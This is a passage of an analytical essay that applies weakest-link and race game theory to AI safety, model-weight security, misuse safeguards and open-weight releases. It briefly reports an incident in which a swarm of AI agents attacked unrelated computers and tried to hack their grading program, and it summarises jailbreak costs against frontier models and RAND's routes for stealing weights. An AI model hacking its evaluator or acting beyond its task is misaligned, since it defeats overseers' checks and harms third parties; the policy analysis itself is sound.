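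Riedl and colleagues let people choose their partners in a 30-round experiment with groups of 8 and 24. Two players interacted only if both agreed to, and each player's payoff rose with the number of partners and depended on the lowest effort among them. Groups of both sizes soon reached the point where everyone chose an effort of 7 and interacted with everyone else, whereas groups of 24 that could not choose partners never coordinated well. Total earnings were 40% to 60% higher when players had the choice. Players who made high efforts had excluded those who made low ones, and the excluded players then raised their efforts to get back in.

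In that experiment, excluding a careless player both punished that player and removed the danger they posed to the others. For many AI risks, exclusion would punish without removing the danger. Countries can refuse to trade with a careless developer, but a dangerous system that it releases could still harm them.

Caparrós and Finus describe an experiment that more closely resembled a treaty. Players could form a team if everyone who had volunteered confirmed. Each member then proposed an effort, and the lowest proposal became binding on the whole team. A member could safely propose 7, since nobody in the team would have to work harder than the others. Players confirmed about 90% of the teams they started, and the lowest effort was usually between 4 and 7. Requiring consensus, which diplomats often see as an obstacle, removed much of the risk of making an ambitious offer.

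Devetag and Ortmann conclude from the range of successful remedies that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. People in ordinary life can usually talk, watch each other and try again. Their conclusion seems reasonable for a firm or a village, but less convincing for countries that hide their work from one another.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

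In all these games, the players knew exactly what each level of effort would bring. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) examines what happens when people have to reach a threshold without knowing where it is. Their situation is closer to that of AI developers, who don't know how much care would prevent a disaster.

Students in Vienna played in groups of ten, each with 20 tokens. A player's first ten contributed tokens cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €0.50 each, while every contributed token returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed the threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each person had to reach the threshold individually, while under summation the group had to reach ten times that amount together. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person. Others knew only that it was between 10 and 20 per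 person (100 to 200 for the group), with every whole number per person equally likely.

In theory, the wide range should hurt summation more than weakest-link. Under summation, one extra token raises the chance of success by about one percentage point, which is worth about €0.15 to the giver. Adding the €0.05 return brings that to about €0.20, well short of the €0.50 the token costs, so there is no equilibrium in which everybody contributes the same high amount. Under weakest-link, if all ten people contribute the same amount within the range, anyone who cuts back by one token lowers the chance of success by about nine percentage points. That costs the person about €1.36 and saves only €0.45, so high contributions can still be an equilibrium.

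The students first played without any contact. They then moved to new groups and played again after everyone had proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. They did not see the first round's results before the second. These were the average chances of reaching the threshold:

| Rule | Known threshold, no messages | Known threshold, with pledges | Wide range, no messages | Wide range, with pledges |
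|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 30% | 90% | 2% | 15% |
| Summation | 30% | 60% | 37% | 50% |

Uncertainty badly hurt the weakest-link groups but had no clear effect on the summation groups, the reverse of what would be expected from the equilibria. Even a narrow range of 14 to 16 tokens cut the success rate of weakest-link groups with pledges to 46%.

The average contribution barely changed. A few people caused the damage, because 5% of players in the wide-range weakest-link game contributed nothing. At that rate, about 40% of randomly formed groups of ten will contain at least one such player. In the experiment, 40% of groups were certain to fail because someone contributed less than 10. A survey of average spending on AI safety could miss this kind of failure.

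The weakest-link result deserves more confidence than the summation result. Barrett and Dannenberg had earlier run a very similar summation experiment in which uncertainty cut the success rate from 80% to 7%. The players in that experiment made similar pledges but contributed only about half of what they promised. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that practice rounds, which only the earlier experiment included, taught people not to trust the pledges.

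For AI, the experiment strengthens the case for a negligence rule. Developers would know how much care they had to take to avoid a penalty, even if nobody knew how much would prevent a disaster. The standard might still be too low to prevent one.

### COVID-19

The pandemic is a rough test of how states behave. In August 2020, Caparrós and Finus argued that containing the virus was a weakest-link task, since an outbreak anywhere put every other country at risk. They applied this to masks, contact tracing and, eventually, supplying a vaccine to everyone. They expected that without international institutions, coordination would fail and produce the worst possible outcome. They were more hopeful about treaties, and thought countries with strong health systems would find it in their own interest to pay weaker ones to do more.

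Countries coordinated poorly early in the COVID-19 pandemic. At the peak of the first wave, European Union countries banned exports of medical equipment even to each other. Governments learned from places the virus had reached earlier, but applied the lessons only to their national strategies.

Much of the gloomy prediction came true. The virus reached almost every country, and variants that arose in one place soon spread to the rest. COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, came closest to the transfers that Caparrós and Finus had in mind. It aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered less than half by then. World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, two years after the organisation declared the emergency over.

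But countries did not all become as careless as the least careful one. New Zealand closed its border and by the end of 2021 had recorded only about fifty deaths from the disease among five million people. The closed border worked like the inner wall of Brooks's islander. It was very expensive, and under a pure weakest-link rule it would have been useless. Containment therefore looks more like a weaker-link task in which countries could protect themselves separately for a while.

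Even well-coordinated governments might have been unable to stamp out the virus once it had spread widely, because people could pass it on before they had symptoms and it also infected animals such as deer. Its spread therefore doesn't prove that poor coordination was to blame.

Discovering a vaccine was a different task, which Caparrós and Finus do not analyse. It fits the best-shot rule that Barrett applied to polio research. Britain authorised BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Most countries left the research to a few others, as the theory predicts. But those few did not wait for one another, and the United States alone paid for several competing candidates, which made sense because any one of them might have failed. Success also brought private benefits, namely profits for companies and early doses for the governments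 that had placed orders.

Everyone could benefit from knowing that a COVID-19 vaccine worked, but each dose could protect only one person. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Countries that had vaccines were in less danger from outbreaks elsewhere, which eventually allowed New Zealand to reopen its border. A best-shot success had made a weakest-link problem less severe, and a breakthrough in AI safety could do the same if it protected its users from systems built carelessly elsewhere.

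### From students to governments and firms

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and in laboratory experiments group size matters most when groups are small. Groups of three sometimes coordinate fully, but groups of six almost never do without help. The experiments therefore give some reason for optimism if the relevant group is two or three leading developers, but very little if it is every organisation that can run a dangerous model.

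Students in these games usually decide alone, whereas companies and governments decide as organisations. Riedl and colleagues mention an experiment in which groups of five small teams coordinated better than groups of five individuals. They also cite evidence that Danish participants coordinate unusually well in groups of up to six. Results may therefore depend a good deal on who is playing, and Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that researchers have paid little attention to whether laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory.

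The most serious mismatch is probably that almost all these players were identical. Everybody earned the most when everybody chose 7, so a promise to choose 7 was easy to believe. Two AI developers in a race may each want the other to be more careful than itself, which makes their pledges harder to believe. Carlsson and colleagues leave unequal players to future research, and Caparrós and Finus call for experiments with payments between such players.

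The students in the laboratory also learned the lowest effort after every round, or at least knew the full payoffs in advance, and they could see their coordination fail at a cost of only a few dollars. AI developers can hide poor safety work, and a weak precaution may go unnoticed for years if nothing tests it. A serious accident might be the first clear sign that somebody had been doing too little.

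## Does the least careful developer set the risk for everyone?

In the weakest-link experiments, one careless student cost the rest of the group a few dollars. A careless AI developer could do far more harm by building a system that people can no longer correct or switch off. Such a system might spread over the internet and do damage in other countries, even if developers there were careful. If one dangerous system anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, preventing one looks like a pure weakest-link problem.

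*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, describes a small-scale example. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

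He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so there may be more than one weak link. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces grades from the summer of 2025 for seven companies' preparations against extreme risks. The best grade was a D, and five companies got an F. The grades are more than a year old, but they suggest that even the most careful developer was far from safe.

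### Risks that multiply

If the developers' risks are independent, their chances of avoiding disaster multiply, as with the ten laboratories in the earlier example, which makes the rule weaker-link. Suppose five developers each have a 1% risk of causing a disaster and a sixth has a 20% risk. The chance of no disaster is 76%. Reducing the worst developer's risk to 1% raises that chance to 94%, while eliminating the other five developers' risks raises it only to 80%.

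Removing one percentage point of risk at the worst developer raises the chance of no disaster by 0.95 points, which is not much more than the 0.77 points gained by removing one at any of the others. The worst developer matters so much because it has far more risk to remove, and removing each point there probably takes less work. If a given amount of work halves a developer's remaining risk, doing that work at the worst developer raises the chance of no disaster from 76% to 86%. The same work at one of the others adds less than half a point.

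Six developers with a risk of about 4.5% each would also give a 76% chance of no disaster, and there would be no reason to single one out. The least careful developer is not always the riskiest, because a careless company with weak models may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one at the frontier.

The risks may not be independent, because developers use similar methods. A flaw that defeats a careful developer's precautions would probably defeat a careless developer's too. In the extreme case, the five careful developers would fail only when the sixth did too. The chance of no disaster would then be 80%. Cutting the sixth developer's risk from 20% to 1% would raise that chance to 99%, while improving only the others would achieve nothing. Shared flaws therefore bring the problem closer to the pure weakest-link rule.

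### When care encourages care

Multiplying risks also affect how much each developer gains from being careful. In *Interdependent Security* (2002), Kunreuther and Heal studied this using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. An airline can screen the bags it checks in itself, but other airlines may transfer unscreened bags to it.

In their example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 95. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of an explosion from its own bags. If the other airline doesn't screen either, there is also a 20% chance that a bomb is transferred from that airline. Screening saves an airline 100 if the other airline screens, which is more than it costs, but only 80 if the other doesn't, because in a fifth of cases a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both airlines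 to screen, at a cost of 95 each, and also for neither to screen, at an expected cost of 280 each.

More generally, let p be the risk from an airline's own bags, q the risk from the other airline, L the loss and c the cost of screening. Both equilibria exist when

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

A bomb in a transferred bag destroys only one plane, but a hacker who breaks into one computer may be able to reach every other computer on the network. An AI catastrophe would be more like the hack. With the same numbers, a computer owner would pay up to 100 for protection if everyone else were protected. An owner who expects nobody else to take precautions would pay at most 80 in a network of two, 33 in a network of six and 13 in a network of ten. Kunreuther and Heal show that this amount falls towards zero as the network grows.

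The argument also applies to AI developers. In an example with six developers, using numbers that are not Kunreuther and Heal's, each has a 20% risk of causing a disaster, which precautions would cut to 1%. Each developer considers taking the precautions as bad as a 10-percentage-point drop in the chance of avoiding a disaster.

| Other developers taking precautions | Gain in the chance of no disaster from one's own precautions |
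|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 points |
| 1 | 7.7 points |
| 2 | 9.5 points |
| 3 | 11.8 points |
| 4 | 14.6 points |
| 5 | 18.1 points |

If none of the six developers takes precautions, none gains by starting alone. If three start, the other three each gain more than 10 points by joining them. Once all six take precautions, the chance of no disaster is 94%, up from 26% when none did, and no developer wants to stop. Economists call this tipping. In this example, a developer has more reason to be careful when the others are careful, which is the opposite of free-riding.

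In a second paper, *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) worked out who should act first. In their example, one of three airlines is more likely than the others to pass on a bomb. Screening costs that airline 200 and the other two 85 each. As long as the riskiest airline doesn't screen, the others would pay at most 63 for screening, so nobody screens. Once it does, the others would pay up to 90, so they screen too. The expected costs of the two safer airlines then fall from 433 to 85 each, so they could afford to pay the riskiest airline to screen.

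Under the assumptions of their general model, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the actors whose carelessness most endangers others, and this group is also the cheapest to persuade. Weber's experiments suggested starting an AI safety agreement with developers that trust one another, but the airline model suggests that a small group of such developers may not bring in the rest if its members are relatively harmless.

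### When rivals cut care to get ahead

Unlike the airlines in these models, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), compete to be first. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

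Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level s, a team that cuts its own by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full care. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Halving the enmity (e) removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

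In this race, a team does best by taking less than full care even when its rival takes full care. With two teams, and with μ and e still equal to 1, its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from one half to two thirds. The rival then has a reason to cut its own safety, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. In the airline model, by contrast, two airlines that both screen may have no reason to stop.

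Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. This doesn't justify hiding safety work. Weber's groups did better when newcomers had seen the earlier results, which showed how much effort the members had made rather than how close they were to winning a race.

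In the race model, the risk depends only on the winner's safety level, so a reckless team that loses does no harm. But cutting safety makes a team faster, so a less careful team is more likely to win and set the risk for everyone.

All this assumes that the first powerful AI ends the race. Whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage is a key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies may instead race indefinitely to stay ahead, and that late entrants to a market sometimes do better than the first. If being first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to cut safety. If several developers keep building powerful systems, each adds its own risk, and the multiplying rule applies again.

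*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three identical companies. Each chooses how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a disaster at any of them destroys what all three hope to gain. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximizes their joint payoff extends it to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% as a scenario target from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of the real risk.

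In Gan's model, the companies go too fast both because each ignores the harm its speed could do to the others and because each wants the prize for arriving early. Averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes these causes, the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The public-good theory of the earlier sections covers only the harm to others, so it would miss a large part of the problem. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk of the race only from 75% to 53.6%, because the companies still have the same reasons to hurry.

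The few experiments on AI races have tested ordinary people, not companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. If companies behave the same way, a developer's carelessness may result partly from its position in the race. A leader that pulls further ahead could then make the developers behind it more dangerous.

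This complicates the idea that a powerful country could provide safety for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues note that some states may have enough resources and self-interest to supply a public good by themselves. But they warn that great powers acting without coordination may intensify the race and so lose some of the benefit.

### Could the strongest developer protect everyone?

If a careful developer had the most capable AI, and that AI could stop the dangerous systems built by others, protection would be a best-shot good, because one successful defender would be enough. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects AI systems to be "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For example, they might find and fix software flaws before a rogue system could exploit them.

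Protection is best-shot only if the defence is ready before the dangerous system appears and works everywhere. A defender that repairs most of the world's computers may still leave a rogue system enough places to run. A more capable AI helps the defender less if attacking is much easier than defending, or if some kinds of harm cannot be stopped once they have begun. The defender must also be willing to protect people outside its own country or customer base.

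If each country has to install its own defences, the problem resembles vaccination. Heal and Kunreuther contrast ordinary airlines with El Al, the Israeli airline, which screened transferred bags as well as its own. An airline that can protect itself completely has less need to do so when other airlines are careful. Tipping is impossible in such cases, and some actors may rely on others' precautions instead of taking their own.

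Free-riding can also return when several actors build defences for everybody. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses two players whose shared system is safe if either player's protective measure works. Each values safety at V and spends cx²/2 on a measure that works with probability x. In equilibrium, each chooses x = V/(V + c). If V is 40% of c, the system has a 49% chance of being safe, compared with 69% if both players choose the x that maximizes their combined payoff.

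A developer that races to build a defence against other developers' systems might cause a disaster with its own. In the example with five developers at 1% and one at 20%, suppose one of the 1% developers races to build a defence that would stop half of the disasters the others might cause. This lowers the overall chance of disaster only if the developer's own risk stays below about 14%. If the defence would stop only a tenth of those disasters, the limit is about 4%. Both limits are lower if the other developers speed up in response.

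Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top" rather than for winning such a race. He wants to show that careful development is possible and use market-like pressure to make other companies copy it. He says, for example, that companies become more interested in adopting Anthropic's practices when recruits who turned them down say they preferred those practices. This approach aims to improve the weaker links rather than make them harmless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are far too low to justify this.

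### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In the passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gives the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on the post pointed out that OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn, but because of safety problems.

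The effect of such a delay depends on the rule. Under the pure weakest-link rule, a pause by any developer except the riskiest changes nothing. If risks multiply and Anthropic is one of the five developers at 1%, removing its risk would raise the chance of no disaster by less than one percentage point. If only the winner's safety matters, a pause could do harm by letting a less careful rival win. The same commenter argued that a careful company shouldn't stop alone if, for example, things have an 80% chance of going well when it moves fast and a 60% chance when a rival does. If the careful company's AI is meant to protect everyone, a delay also postpones that protection.

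Gan's model is a little more favourable to restraint. When one company adopts the slower pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. Restraint by one company therefore lowers the risk, though much less than a rule that binds everyone. In the tipping example above, one careful developer would not bring in the others, but it would leave only two more to persuade.

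Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had postponed one training run while continuing the rest of its research and development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reports that the group's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The two judgements are compatible, because six weeks can be a serious sacrifice for a company in a close race and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also excludes any benefit from better security and alignment, which may be the larger part of what the delay achieves.

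Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day promise as hopelessly inadequate.

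Amodei concludes that companies should slow down but not stop. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that binds all American frontier companies and includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and he supports attempts to coordinate with China. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If those talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

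Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei's first essay argued that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down alone for as long as Lifland thinks necessary.

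## Is model security a weakest-link problem?

Amodei's and Lifland's plans both depend on the United States keeping its lead over China, and it could lose much of that lead if someone stole a leading model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research institute RAND (2024), cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. A thief could also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

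Model security covers several cases that don't all follow the same rule, and not all of them involve a public good. It seems like a weakest-link problem because thieves look for the easiest way in, but the weak link could be a door at one company, a partner that holds a copy of the model, a rival with an equally good model, or a public chatbot that people can trick into helping with an attack.

### Ways into one company

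RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software and guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. Some cost little. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a device. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. A company might guard its main servers well and still lose the model because somebody left a less secure copy elsewhere.

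So the weakest-link rule holds across the different routes to the weights. Along any single route, the best-shot rule fits better, because a thief has to get past every layer of protection and one layer that holds is enough. A company's security X is roughly

X = min(max(layers on route 1), max(layers on route 2), …)

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each layer of security, independently of the others. The attacker gets past two layers 9% of the time and four layers less than 1% of the time. But if a company protects one route with four layers and overlooks a second route with only one, an attacker who can try both gets in 31% of the time.

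Securing a model's weights is a management problem more than a public goods problem, because one company controls all the routes to them and can move money from the strong routes to the weak ones. In line with the weakest-link rule, RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, and generally to finish one level of security before paying for the next. RAND defined five levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

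| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

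RAND's model system has two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

The leading developers have not come close since. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most of them had nearly finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, while some were much further behind. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). These sources suggest that security improved little over eighteen months in which the models became far more capable, though neither is a published audit.

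Two incidents in 2026 fit this pattern. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April through a contractor's access, on the same day that Anthropic began a limited release. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* how a cybersecurity start-up, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Using a model or an employee's account can be a step towards copying the weights, though it is not the same thing.

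### Other holders of the same model

Model security is closest to a pure weakest-link problem when developers let other organisations, such as cloud companies or customers who run the model on their own machines, hold a copy. All the copies are equally capable, so a thief can choose the one with the worst protection.

RAND counted one leak, or arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Both leaks came from outside the developer. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A model from the French company Mistral leaked a year later, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

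As with the ten laboratories, each extra holder adds some risk, even if it is careful. But the developer decides who gets a copy, so it can require good security and avoid the risk from careless partners by refusing them. Exclusion worked the same way in the experiment where players chose their partners. It doesn't work against a rival that trains its own model.

### Developers of comparable models

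Among rival developers, the one with the worst security may not matter at all, because its model may not be worth stealing. The minimum therefore has to take capability into account. Let kᵢ be the capability of developer i's model and sᵢ its security level. An attacker of class a can rob any developer whose level is below a, and the best model it can get has capability

K(a) = the largest kᵢ among developers with sᵢ < a

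Here is an invented example with four developers.

| Developer | Capability of its best model | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| B | 96 | 3 |
| C | 90 | 2 |
| D | 50 | 1 |

A class 3 crime syndicate can steal from C and D, so it takes C's model, which has a capability of 90. A class 4 intelligence agency can steal from anyone and takes A's. Improving D's security changes neither outcome, although D is the weakest link in the ordinary sense. Raising C to SL3 leaves the syndicate with D's model, at 50. If only A reaches SL4, the agency takes B's model instead and loses only 4 points. A, B and C would all have to reach SL4 to limit the agency to D's model.

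If models become dangerous at a capability of 80, then A, B and C form a weakest-link group and D is outside it. D will join the group when its models reach 80, even if the leaders are far ahead by then. A security agreement that starts with today's leading developers would need to admit others as their models reach that threshold.

Thieves can also get much of a model's capability without its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that Chinese companies are distilling American frontier models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Securing the data centre doesn't prevent this, because the answers go out to customers.

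Research methods are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can pass some of them on. Since rival developers probably discover many of the same methods, an employee at any of them could be the weak link. Even perfect security for the weights would not stop methods from leaking in these ways.

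### Safeguards against misuse

Many people who want an AI model's help with an attack will open an account rather than steal the model, and then try to get around its safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters on its answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, compared four frontier models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. FAR.AI estimated that a reliable way to break either of the first two, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

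FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can access. That follows if people who are refused by one model try another, which FAR.AI thinks they probably will but did not measure.

Model security is closer to a weakest-link problem the more misusers switch to another model after being refused. Suppose two well-defended models have 80% of all misusers between them and refuse them all, while two poorly defended models have 10% each and refuse none. If misusers never switch, 20% of them get help, and repairing one of the poor models cuts that to 10%. The total is a weighted sum, with each model's share of misusers as its weight. If everyone who is refused switches, every misuser gets help, and repairing one poor model achieves nothing until the other is repaired too. If half of those refused switch, 60% get help, and repairing one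 poor model lowers that only to 55%.

Real misusers probably differ in this respect, because opening a second account takes minutes and a determined attacker has little reason to stop at one refusal. But each attempt gives some company a chance to notice, and people acting on a passing impulse may give up. Attackers also want a capable model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, after falsely telling it that the work was legitimate security testing. The group could have used Chinese models with weaker safeguards, but it chose Claude. Misuse safeguards therefore look like a weaker-link problem, in which a poorly safeguarded model matters more the more capable it is.

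FAR.AI's results also count against the simplest version of the theory. Under a pure weakest-link rule, developers should match their least careful rival, since any extra effort is wasted. Yet the costs of breaking the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. Anthropic and OpenAI may be protecting their reputations, guarding against lawsuits, or expecting that many misusers won't switch to a model that is easier to break.

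The weaker developers could catch up by using existing defences, because FAR.AI found only known kinds of weakness, which those defences address. But they seem unlikely to do so voluntarily. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that xAI, the developer of Grok, fell from fourth to seventh place in a general index of AI safety and received a failing grade.

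### How open-weight models limit what security can buy

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that publishing the weights cannot be undone. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove the model's refusal training.

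Some open-weight models hardly need such changes. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyber-attack or risky biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. Even if every closed model had perfect safeguards, people could still get from open-weight models whatever abilities those models have.

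That makes the protection temporary. A dangerous ability gets out of its developers' control at the earliest of several dates:

T = min(date of a theft, date of a lasting break in the safeguards, date of an equally capable open-weight model)

If thieves would otherwise take a model two months after its release, and an open-weight model will match it six and a half months after release, preventing the theft delays others' access to that level of capability by four and a half months. Security that lasted ten years would not lengthen the delay. Theft and open release are not equally serious, because a thief may keep the model to itself, whereas anyone can use a published model.

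Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models, based on when a closed model had reached its score of 337 on a general index. The best closed model scored 368 by then. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026.

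Estimates of how far open models lag vary with the test. In July, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the general index might understate the gap.

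All these figures also count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that developers may have had equally good private models earlier, so stopping the theft of an unreleased model could delay others for longer than the figures suggest. Preventing distillation would also lengthen the gap if some open-weight developers improve their models by distilling closed ones, as the American agencies' warning suggests.

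How much the extra months help depends on what defenders do with them. If software companies used the best closed models to find and repair 10% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, they would have repaired 27% after three months and about half after six and a half. They also need to deliver the repairs quickly, because a published repair can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A few months would probably help less in biology, since building vaccine factories or stockpiling protective equipment takes much longer than updating a browser.

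### The debate over open release

People have good reasons to publish model weights. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending anybody their data, adapt it to unusual tasks, and rely on it without fearing that the developer will change or withdraw it. AISI uses such models for some of its safety research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases for East African farmers who have no signal.

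Developers also have business reasons to publish model weights. The Chinese company Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, which helps it spread. Krywko also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape".

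Publishing a model has opposite effects on two public goods. The best open-weight model is a best-shot good, because one developer pays for it and everyone can use it. But keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation is a weakest-link good, because a single developer can end it for everyone by publishing a model with that ability. When that happens depends on the developer most willing to publish.

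The harm from a release therefore depends on what people can already download. Releasing a model no more dangerous than the best open-weight one adds little risk, but releasing one that matches the best closed models at designing pathogens could add a great deal. RAND similarly argued in 2024 that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. This test does not affect most current uses, but someone has to measure dangerous abilities before the release because it can't be reversed.

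Governments have been reluctant to intervene. Mozilla reports that the United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, who lead in open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

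### Why companies protect too little

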